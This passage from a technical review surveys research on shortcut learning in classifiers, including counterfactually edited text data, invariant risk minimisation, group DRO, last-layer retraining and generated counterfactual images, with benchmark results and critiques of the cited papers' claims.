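The pretrained model also mattered. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on equally many ordinary pairs. For RoBERTa, the scores were 70.0% and 73.8%. Joshi and He suggest that a model with better pretraining can already learn the varied core features in ordinary data, so it gains less when people point some of them out. If so, current models might gain even less, but two models from 2018 and 2019 are a poor basis for extrapolation. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues still described the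 evidence on edited data as mixed, then reported their own gains from pairing.

### Shortcuts that the edits strengthened

Label-flipping edits can strengthen the cues that editors use, such as "no" in contradictions. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals. On the "false is not true" test, RoBERTa's accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. On real MultiNLI examples in which the hypothesis contains a negation word but is not a contradiction, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%, so the weakness was not limited to an artificial phrase.

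The second cue was word overlap. In SNLI, a hypothesis that shares nearly all its words with the premise is usually entailed by it. Among pairs with more than 90% overlap, the share of entailments was higher in the edited data than in the ordinary data. It is less clear whether this affected the trained models. On the challenge set for this shortcut, where the right answer is never entailment, models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% accuracy. Scores that low reveal little about whether one model relied on overlap more than the other.

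### The evidence on the other side

Kaushik and colleagues had already published a more favourable account in 2020, based on the noise experiments described earlier. Joshi and He call their own analysis complementary to it, although the two are sometimes presented as conflicting.

For BERT trained on film reviews, replacing the edited words with random ones lowered accuracy by 18.4 points on IMDb and 31.4 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by 16.1 and 13.6 points, respectively. For NLI, the researchers used SNLI pairs in which people had highlighted at least ten words as reasons for the label. They used only two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

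| Words replaced in training | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 75.6% | 77.9% |
| All highlighted words | 71.9% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| All other words | 85.4% | 70.8% | 72.8% |

Without the highlighted words, accuracy on MultiNLI fell almost to chance. Part of the difference comes from the choice of pairs, many of which had more highlighted words than other words. As a check, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiments with words that an automatic method had picked as important, and did not find the pattern they had predicted for core features. The words people highlighted evidently contain information that the automatically picked words do not.

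These experiments show that the words people edit or highlight matter, which Joshi and He accept, but not that the remaining words are spurious. If the remaining words were spurious, replacing them with random words should have raised accuracy on other datasets. It did so slightly for a linear classifier on Yelp, but with BERT it lowered accuracy by 13.6 points on Yelp and by about 5 on MultiNLI. The drop with BERT is what one would expect if editors had left some core features unchanged, though it isn't proof, because random words also make a text harder to read.

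A direct comparison of accuracy is a better argument for edited data. Kaushik and colleagues repeated their size-matched test on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp text, using four kinds of classifier and balanced test sets. Classifiers trained on the edited data were more accurate in all 12 comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. In every case, classifiers trained on human edits were also more accurate than those trained on reviews that style-transfer programs had rewritten to flip the sentiment.

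Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) found an effect in the same direction on other data. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, they trained BERT to detect sentiment, sexism and hate speech, replacing up to half of the original examples with edited ones. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two classes, first for the original data and then for the same-sized mixture of original and edited examples.

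| Task | Test from the same source | Test from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

Edits lowered all three scores on familiar data and raised all three on unfamiliar data, which is what removing a shortcut should do.

It is unclear why edits helped here and not in NLI. One possible reason is that opinions depend on a fairly limited vocabulary and an editor who reverses a long review has to change it in many places, so the edits come closer to being complete. In NLI, almost any word can decide the label, and an editor usually changes only one or two. The test data may also matter, since film genres don't help predict the sentiment of an Amazon review of a kitchen appliance, whereas SNLI's give-away words still predict the label on MultiNLI.

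A model can rely too heavily on what the editors changed, even where the edits raise its overall score. For example, an editor might make "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". From this pair, a classifier learns to associate the gendered word with sexism, although most sentences about women are not sexist. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested for this with posts that mention gender or identity. BERT wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless posts as sexist after training on original data and 37% after training on a mixture of original and edited data. For hate speech, the figures were 36% and 43%.

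The classifier trained on edits also missed fewer sexist posts, 33% compared with 64%, so it was partly just more likely to flag any post. In one case the edits reduced false alarms, with BERT's rate falling from 24% to 8% on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors. When Sen and colleagues separated the edits by type, training on those that changed identity words produced the most false alarms on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other kinds reduced the false alarms without lowering the F1 score.

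## Sorting data into environments and groups, 2019 to 2025

Editing examples costs money, and editors bring their own habits into the data. Other methods leave the examples unchanged and record the conditions under which each was collected. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that many datasets once had such a record and lost it. Different writers produced the handwritten digits in the MNIST benchmark under different conditions. Its makers shuffled the writers together to make the training and test sets alike, which removed the evidence about what stays the same across writers.

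Arjovsky and colleagues use the example of telling cows from camels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pastures, and 90% of those photographed in another. A network trained on the pooled photographs can use the grass to identify cows. But if the countries are treated as separate environments, the data show that the link between cows and grass varies, while the animal's shape indicates a cow equally well in both.

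### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which one and the same classifier *w* is the best possible in every environment. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment *e*, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e.$$

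Checking the condition would take a separate optimisation for every environment and every candidate $\Phi$. The practical version replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction and *w* is a number that multiplies it. If scaling the predictions up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative there is not zero, which adds a penalty to the training objective.

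A small example from the paper shows why more than one environment is necessary. Let $X_1$ be a cause of *Y* and $X_2$ an effect of it:

$$X_1 = u_1,\qquad Y = X_1 + u_y,\qquad X_2 = Y + u_2.$$

The noise terms $u_1$ and $u_y$ both have variance *s*, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and $u_2$ has variance 1. Ordinary regression gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(s+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $s/(s+1)$. It therefore relies almost entirely on the effect, with a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. For a linear rule $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$ and squared loss, the derivative in the penalty works out as

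$$2\left[\,s\,(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2) + v_2^2\,\right].$$

In a single environment, infinitely many rules make this zero, including the regression's own solution. It is zero at two different values of *s* only if $v_2$ is 0 and $v_1$ is either 1 or 0. Setting $v_1$ to 1 gives the causal rule, while setting it to 0 gives a rule that predicts nothing and is excluded by its higher loss.

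### Colored MNIST

To test the method on a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST. They gave digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 another, then flipped the label of a random 25% of the images, so even a model that recognises every digit predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

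| Rule or method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only, by construction | 85% | 10% |
| Digit only, by construction | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network given ordinary training mostly learned the colour. Its training accuracy was slightly higher than colour alone allows, presumably because it memorised some of the exceptions. The network trained with IRM mostly learned the digit, although nobody had specified colour as the feature to ignore. Its accuracy came within about six percentage points of that of a network that never saw the colours.

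The penalty has to be strong to have this effect. The best colour-only rule for the pooled data assigns a probability of 85% to the label that the colour indicates, which is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. Its squared derivatives add up to 0.015, and its losses to 0.85. The best digit-only rule has no penalty, but its losses add up to 1.12, so it has the lower total only when $\lambda$ is above about 19.

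It is therefore hard to choose $\lambda$. If a researcher picks the value with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, $\lambda$ ends up near zero and the model relies on the colour rule. Picking the value based on the test environment uses information that the method is supposed to do without.

### When invariance learning fails

The training environments must differ in the right way. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset give no new information, because both follow the same distribution, and that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations. There must also be enough environments. In the linear case, each one adds a single equation that the rule must satisfy, so with many features and few environments, many rules satisfy all the equations, and some of these can use spurious features. The paper's guarantee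 for linear models requires roughly $d - r + d/r$ environments, where *d* is the number of input dimensions and *r* is the rank of the representation, or about seven for ten dimensions and a rank of 5. Arjovsky and colleagues had no such proof for neural networks, although two environments were enough on Colored MNIST.

Other versions of the task gave less encouraging results. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label has two colours, in a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a network trained on grey images worked perfectly. If the labels shared no colours, the theory predicts IRM's failure, because colour would identify the label equally well in both environments and so count as invariant. In some experiments, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour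 the stable feature and the digit the unstable one. The practical penalty's failures were more evident there than in the original arrangement. Success on the original task is therefore weak evidence that the penalty finds whichever feature is stable.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods more broadly. Both researchers had also co-written the IRM paper. Published comparisons differed in datasets, architectures and ways of choosing settings, so they built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three selection criteria. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, performed as well as the state of the art on all the datasets. They also argued that an algorithm for this problem is incomplete unless it includes a method for choosing its settings, the same difficulty that arose with $\lambda$ above.

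The DomainBed and Colored MNIST results are compatible. In Colored MNIST, the shortcut predicts the label better than the core feature does in training, but its relationship to the label reverses in the test, so a method designed for that situation has a large advantage. The DomainBed result suggests that such an advantage does not carry over to datasets whose environments differ in less clear-cut ways.

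### Minimising the worst group's loss

Minimising the loss in the worst environment instead of the average loss still cannot discover the invariant rule, because, as Arjovsky and colleagues show, it amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses. On Colored MNIST, for example, the colour rule is right for 80% of images in the worse of the two training environments, compared with 75% for the digit rule.

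The objective works much better when the data are divided by label and spurious feature together. Among images whose colour disagrees with their label, the colour rule is always wrong. Sagawa and colleagues used this kind of division in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises

$$\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

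where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group *g*. The 56 waterbirds on land, which hardly count in ordinary training, determine the whole objective here whenever their average loss is the highest. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not at test time.

Group DRO has a weakness when the network is large enough to memorise its training data. If the loss on every example is close to zero, so is the worst group's loss, and the new objective has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compared group DRO with ordinary training under three conditions: full training, training with a strong penalty on large weights, and training stopped early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, first for ordinary training and then for group DRO.

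| Condition | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Gender is the spurious feature, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the groups depend on whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.

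Without extra regularisation, group DRO added 17 points on Waterbirds, almost nothing on MultiNLI and nothing on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues say it brought no improvement in this setting, which is wrong for Waterbirds, but their general conclusion holds because the gains were much larger and more consistent once the networks could no longer fit every training example.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant to be tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group priority even when its training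 loss is somewhat lower.

### Discarding most of the data

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues reported that much simpler balancing methods, if carefully tuned, could compete with the special objectives. One method discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds this keeps 224 of the 4,795 images, 56 from each of the four groups. On CelebA it keeps 5,548 images (3.4%), and on MultiNLI 9,126 sentence pairs (4.4%).

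*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports results for both pruning and group DRO. Pruning reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. The gap was larger on MultiNLI, where pruning reached 68.9% and group DRO 77.7%. Pruning did surprisingly well on Waterbirds, given that it removed over 95% of the training images. One explanation is that the network had already learned most of what it needed from ImageNet.

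Kirichenko and colleagues point out that keeping all the data and sampling the groups at equal rates does not give the same robustness as discarding examples to balance the groups. Equal sampling repeats the rare examples many times, so the network can memorise them, as it did in the first group DRO experiments.

### Retraining only the last layer

Most classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which turns an image or text into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which adds these numbers up with different weights to get a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether shortcuts come from the features or from the weights. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has the following steps:

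1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and use the rest of the network to compute the features of some held-out examples, for which group labels are available.
3. Draw a random subset of these examples in which all groups are equally large, and train a new last layer on it by logistic regression.
4. Repeat this ten times with different subsets and average the weights.

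The regression includes a penalty that sets many weights to zero, because there are few examples compared with the number of features. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune. The second stage takes minutes even for a dataset as large as ImageNet.

The comparison below includes two methods that estimate the groups of the training examples. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, treats the examples that network gets wrong as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second network. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses a small labelled set to learn to predict group labels. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy.

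| Method | Group labels, training data | Group labels, held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| JTT | None | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| SSA | None | Training and tuning | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| Pruning to equal groups | All | Tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | All | Tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
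| Last-layer retraining | None | Training and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Retraining one layer matched group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA and came within three points on MultiNLI, without group labels on the training data. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighting each group by its share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps predict the label in that mix of groups.

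Retraining also made the outcome less sensitive to the first-stage training settings. Across eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% after ordinary training and from 88.0% to 93.1% after retraining. A published gain over ordinary training on this benchmark therefore depends heavily on which settings the researchers chose for the baseline.

### Missing or underweighted

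These results suggest that the network had learned to recognise the birds but gave that information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
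| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without the misleading background, the network trained on perfectly correlated data classified the birds about as well as the one trained on balanced data. The score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird contributes +1 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background contributes −1.5. A waterbird on land then scores −0.5 and is misclassified, while the same bird on grey scores +1 and is classified correctly.

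The researchers also trained a network to classify the background instead of the bird, and it used the bird as a shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 93.1% with the birds removed. The network learned both features and mixed them, regardless of which one was irrelevant to the task.

This is consistent with the argument that perfectly correlated labels cannot determine which feature a network should use. That argument concerns the choice between two rules, and a network can represent a feature without relying on it. The balanced held-out data supply the missing information about which rule is right, and less of this information is needed because fitting a few weights takes far fewer examples than training a network. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer on the same small balanced set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%.

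In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then used last-layer retraining to test whether group DRO teaches a network better features. If it does, its advantage over ordinary training should remain after both networks get a new last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After retraining, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, none of the group-based methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points. These methods had therefore mostly improved the weighting of features that ordinary training also learns.

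The choice of pretrained model made a bigger difference. Across models, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose roughly in line with ordinary accuracy. With ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, ordinary training followed by retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On the satellite images, where the task is to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use around the world, the best accuracy for the worst region was 50%.

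### Where retraining fails

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network already has. On Waterbirds, many of those features came from pretraining on ImageNet. Without pretraining, ordinary training scored 6.9% on the worst group, and retraining the last layer raised this to 53.9%, barely better than guessing between two classes. A pretrained network reached 88.7% when only a new last layer was trained on Waterbirds. This weakens the claim that ordinary training on Waterbirds teaches a network about birds, because the pretrained network could already recognise them. On CelebA, which has over 30 times as many images, retraining reached 85.0% without any pretraining, so a network can learn the features it needs from a large enough dataset.

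The second kind of failure occurs when the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and doesn't improve predictions on the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half shows a 0 or a 1 and whose bottom half, which determines the label, shows something harder to classify. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied entirely on it and scored 0% on the worst group. Training a new last layer restored high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or items of clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks.

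Some of the successful recoveries may be weak evidence of what the network had learned from the bottom half. As a control, the researchers trained a network on only the top digits, then fitted a new last layer to the full images. It scored 92.5% with digits in the bottom half, 92.1% with clothing and 61.4% with vehicles. For clothing and vehicles, this was about as good as retraining the last layer of a network trained on perfectly correlated data. Generic shape features were apparently enough to tell a coat from a dress. When the halves agreed in 99% of training images or fewer, retraining did better than this control in all three versions, which is good evidence that the network had learned the core feature from the data.

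The new layer also works better when it is fitted to held-out examples. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted it to balanced examples from the training set instead of held-out ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Training the feature extractor without the rare groups, then using them only for the last layer, raised these scores to 89.0% and 66.5%. This is probably because a network represents memorised rare examples differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to the memorised examples works less well on new ones.

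Reweighting existing features explains only part of the change in the 2018 texture experiments. Retraining the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on stylised images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. When stylised and ordinary images were used together, retraining the last layer improved accuracy on corrupted images by about one point, and training the whole network improved it by about six.

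Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data. They found that it could improve the worst group's accuracy but that the retrained model remained susceptible to spurious correlations. These findings are compatible because a model that scores higher on the worst known group relies less on the shortcut that defines the groups, but may still use it to some extent, along with unlabelled shortcuts.

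### When the cue and the label never separate

Group DRO and pruning need examples from every group, so they cannot be used if, for instance, every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. More than one rule fits such data, and Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network to find several. The network has one feature extractor and two or more last layers, called heads. Each head must classify the training data correctly, and the heads should also make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used.

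For a pair of heads with predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, the extra loss is their mutual information,

$$\sum_{a,b} p(\hat y_1\!=\!a,\ \hat y_2\!=\!b)\,\log\frac{p(\hat y_1\!=\!a,\ \hat y_2\!=\!b)}{p(\hat y_1\!=\!a)\,p(\hat y_2\!=\!b)}.$$

If the unlabelled images show both animals equally often on both backgrounds, a head that classifies the animal and a head that classifies the background have a mutual information of zero. Two identical heads have a mutual information of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, as do two heads that always give opposite labels. The method does not simply reward disagreement, because a head could then reverse the other's labels while using the same feature. A further term stops a head from giving the same label to every unlabelled image.

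A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. These labels supply the missing information. Lee and colleagues report that on data with perfectly correlated cues, their method with 4 labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. A person could also choose a head without labels from the new setting, by looking at which part of the image each one uses.

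The method needs no group labels, but it needs unlabelled images in which the cue does not always match the true class. The loss works best if the cue and the class are statistically independent in those images. If 95% of the animals in the new setting still appeared on their usual background, a head that classified by animal and a head that classified by background would have a mutual information of about 0.49. Minimising it would push the heads away from the two rules the method is meant to find. A head must also be able to learn the core feature.

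### Fewer group labels, 2021 to 2025

Group labels are expensive, and collecting them requires knowing which shortcut to label. Several methods therefore try to reconstruct the grouping. Teney and colleagues did this for visual question answering in 2021, to recover environments from data that had been shuffled together. Kirichenko and colleagues count Teney's method among those that use prior knowledge of the type of bias. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method, EIIL, that infers environments automatically when they are unlabeled.

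Methods that infer the groups still need some group labels. JTT needs none for the training data, but its users choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, and calculating that requires group labels. JTT also needs the training data to contain some exceptions to the shortcut, because it finds them by looking for examples that its first model misclassifies.

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) retrains the last layer without group labels. It searches a varied set of examples for features shared by images of different classes that the model gives the same label. For instance, if the model labels both a landbird on water and a waterbird on water as "waterbird", the features they share in the network's representation probably include the water. The method then fits a new last layer with a penalty for using these shared features. The search finds shortcuts that people might not think to label,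 such as a few particular pixels. But two classes can also share a core feature, and the examples must include some that the shortcut causes the model to misclassify.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) introduces InterpoLL, which blends the representation of a typical example with that of an exception from the same class, instead of changing the weights on their loss. Applied to Waterbirds, it would give the representation of a waterbird on water some features of a waterbird on land. The label stays correct, but the background becomes a less reliable sign of it. This resembles a label-preserving edit but doesn't require a realistic image or sentence.

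InterpoLL must separate typical examples from exceptions within each class. For a shortcut with two values, such as land and water, this separation gives the same information as a group label, whether a person provides it or an algorithm guesses it. Korakakis and colleagues report higher accuracy on exceptions than with ordinary training or earlier methods on several language tasks, without a loss on typical examples. The gains held for three types of language model, including the decoder-only type behind most current chatbots, so the result is more relevant to current systems than experiments with ResNet-50 or BERT. It does not show how large the gains would be for the largest models.

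## Generated counterfactual images, 2021 to 2026

If every waterbird in the training set is on water, researchers can also create the missing images of waterbirds on land. Earlier image edits each changed one thing in a fixed way. Stylized-ImageNet randomised texture, and inpainting removed objects from COCO photographs. From 2021, researchers used generative models, which learn to produce new images, to make a wider range of edits.

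A generative model also learns the correlations in its training data. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, give the example of a standard model trained on images in which each digit always has the same colour. If all the zeros are red, the model cannot generate a green one. To avoid this, they generated the object's shape, its texture and the background separately, then combined them.

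### Three parts and a formula

Their counterfactual generative network (CGN) has one part for each of these properties. The shape part produces a mask *m*, which is close to 1 inside the object and close to 0 outside it. The texture part produces an image *f* filled with the object's surface pattern, and the background part produces a scene *b* without the object. A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel:

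$$x = m\odot f + (1-m)\odot b.$$

For ImageNet, each part starts as a copy of BigGAN, an existing image generator. During training, the original BigGAN turns random noise and a class label into an image, and the three parts must reproduce that image from the same noise and label. One part could do this alone if the mask were 1 everywhere and the "texture" were the whole picture. Sauer and Geiger therefore gave each part its own loss:

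- The mask must be nearly black and white, and the object must cover between 10% and 90% of the image.
- The texture must resemble a grid of 36 small patches taken from inside the object, which preserves local patterns but not the outline.
- The background must contain nothing that a separate, pretrained network recognises as a prominent object. During training, the object shrinks until it disappears.

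When the researchers removed the texture or background loss, the parts no longer separated.

After training, the shape, texture and background parts each receive their own random label. With 1,000 classes there are a billion combinations, so an image can have an ostrich's shape and a strawberry's texture. A classifier then learns to predict the shape label. Since the other two labels are independent of it, texture and background no longer help predict it.

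### Results on digits and photographs

Sauer and Geiger first used three versions of the MNIST digits in which colours or textures indicated the digit during training but were random at test time. Chance accuracy was 10%.

| Training | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Also ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
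| Also CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | – | 78.9% | 76.8% |

In the control (second row), ordinary generated images barely helped, so the improvement came from the new combinations rather than from having more images.

The comparison with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is less even. IRM has to find the stable feature by comparing environments, whereas the CGN classifier learns from the shape label because its designers already know that shape is the core feature. Sauer and Geiger also tried a version without this knowledge, training one classifier for each part and testing all three on data with different strengths of correlation. Only the shape classifier's accuracy stayed steady, at about 85%, which identified shape as the stable feature.

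"Counterfactual Generative Networks" (2021) used a ResNet-50 with three final layers on ImageNet, one each for shape, texture and background, and averaged their predictions. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 54.8% for the shape layer and 16.7% for the texture layer, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary network. The averaged predictions were 74.0% accurate on ImageNet, down from 76.1% for the ordinary network. The shape layer's own accuracy cannot be determined from this average.

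A second test used ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes. In some versions of the dataset, the object appears on a new background, taken from an image of either the same class or a random one.

| Training | Original images | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and CGN images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
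| Random-background images only | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

The CGN images reduced the accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds by 4.0 points. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, while accuracy on matching backgrounds fell by 2.8. The smaller gap means that the network depends less on the background, but its object recognition improved by much less than 4.0 points.

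All these test images were synthetic or edited, so the results do not show how the classifiers would perform under a real change of conditions. The generated images were also less realistic than BigGAN's. Sauer and Geiger say the generated images were too poor to improve ordinary ImageNet accuracy, and that the approach fails where there is no clear foreground, as in medical images.

*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) objects that the fixed structure does not generalise to images with an unknown number of underlying factors. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) adds that the BigGAN components can make the CGN computationally demanding. However, training the CGN took 12 hours on a single consumer graphics card, because a pretrained BigGAN was available.

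### Editing with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, often guided by a text description. To edit an existing photograph, a program can add some noise to it and have the model remove that noise, guided by a new description. Adding more noise allows a larger change but preserves less of the original.

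Dunlap and colleagues used language models to choose the descriptions in ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation), published in 2023. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) describes its aim as putting a dataset's domains into words, then editing the training images accordingly. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the steps for a setting in which some images from the test conditions are available:

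1. A captioning model, BLIP, describes each of these images.
2. GPT-4 summarises the captions as a list of domains, without mentioning the classes.
3. An image model uses the resulting prompts to generate additional training data.

For birds, the list might include "in a bamboo forest" or "on a beach". Nobody has to name the shortcut, but the sample images must show how the new conditions differ from the old ones.

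*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* criticises ALIA for using no feedback. ALIA does not check which images are difficult for the classifier or revise a prompt after seeing the result. The paper reports that its method, which does both, was more accurate and needed less generated data. The criticism follows from how ALIA works, but the comparison comes from the paper proposing the rival method.

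In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to disagree on unlabelled images, as Lee and colleagues did, but generated the images with unprompted diffusion models instead of collecting them.

This works only if a diffusion model can produce combinations missing from its training data. Scimeca and colleagues trained one on images in which a simple object's shape, colour, orientation and size were perfectly correlated. Early in training, it produced many new combinations but poor images. Midway, it generated recognisable images with some new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that no heart had in the training data. Late in training, it reproduced the data almost exactly, including the correlation.

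They then trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 classifiers on these shapes and on two sets of faces. Without the disagreement loss, every classifier relied on the shortcut. The table gives the best of five disagreement losses for each source of images. The last column gives average accuracy on data like the training data, first without a disagreement loss and then with the best loss on generated images.

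| Dataset and shortcut | Off the shortcut, generated images | Off the shortcut, real images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, colour | 11% | 16% | 100.0% → 78.6% |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 23% | 38% | 92.0% → 81.6% |
| CelebA, pale skin | 9% | 14% | 85.7% → 65.0% |

The paper's claim that this is "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues" is too strong, since at least 77% of the classifiers still followed the shortcut. Accuracy also fell. A classifier can switch between perfectly correlated cues without losing accuracy, so the drop suggests that disagreement made many classifiers worse at using any cue.

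The ensemble could still be useful, because one good classifier is enough if there is a way to find it. With one of the losses, about two of the 100 classifiers trained on the shapes relied mainly on shape. It might take only a few labelled examples with separated cues to identify them.

### The Whac-A-Mole objection

Most edits target one or two suspected shortcuts, but real images may contain many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that mitigating one shortcut makes a model rely more on others.

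Li and colleagues built two benchmarks to study shortcut learning. In one of them, UrbanCars, the task is to classify a car's body type, and both the background and a second object in the picture are shortcuts. The training set has 4,000 images for each of the two classes, so only the shortcuts are imbalanced. Each image is labelled for body type, background and second object, so researchers can measure accuracy when the background, the object or both conflict with the car.

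The other benchmark, ImageNet-W, adds a watermark to ordinary ImageNet test images. The watermark leaves the object recognisable, but it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Li and colleagues found the Whac-A-Mole pattern across several architectures, large pretrained models and methods designed to combat shortcuts. They proposed an ensemble of last layers that they say avoids it.

Steinmann and colleagues conclude that passing a test for known shortcuts does not show that a model uses meaningful features, because the model may have switched to an unknown shortcut. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for mitigating several shortcuts at once, but describes their interactions as unknown.

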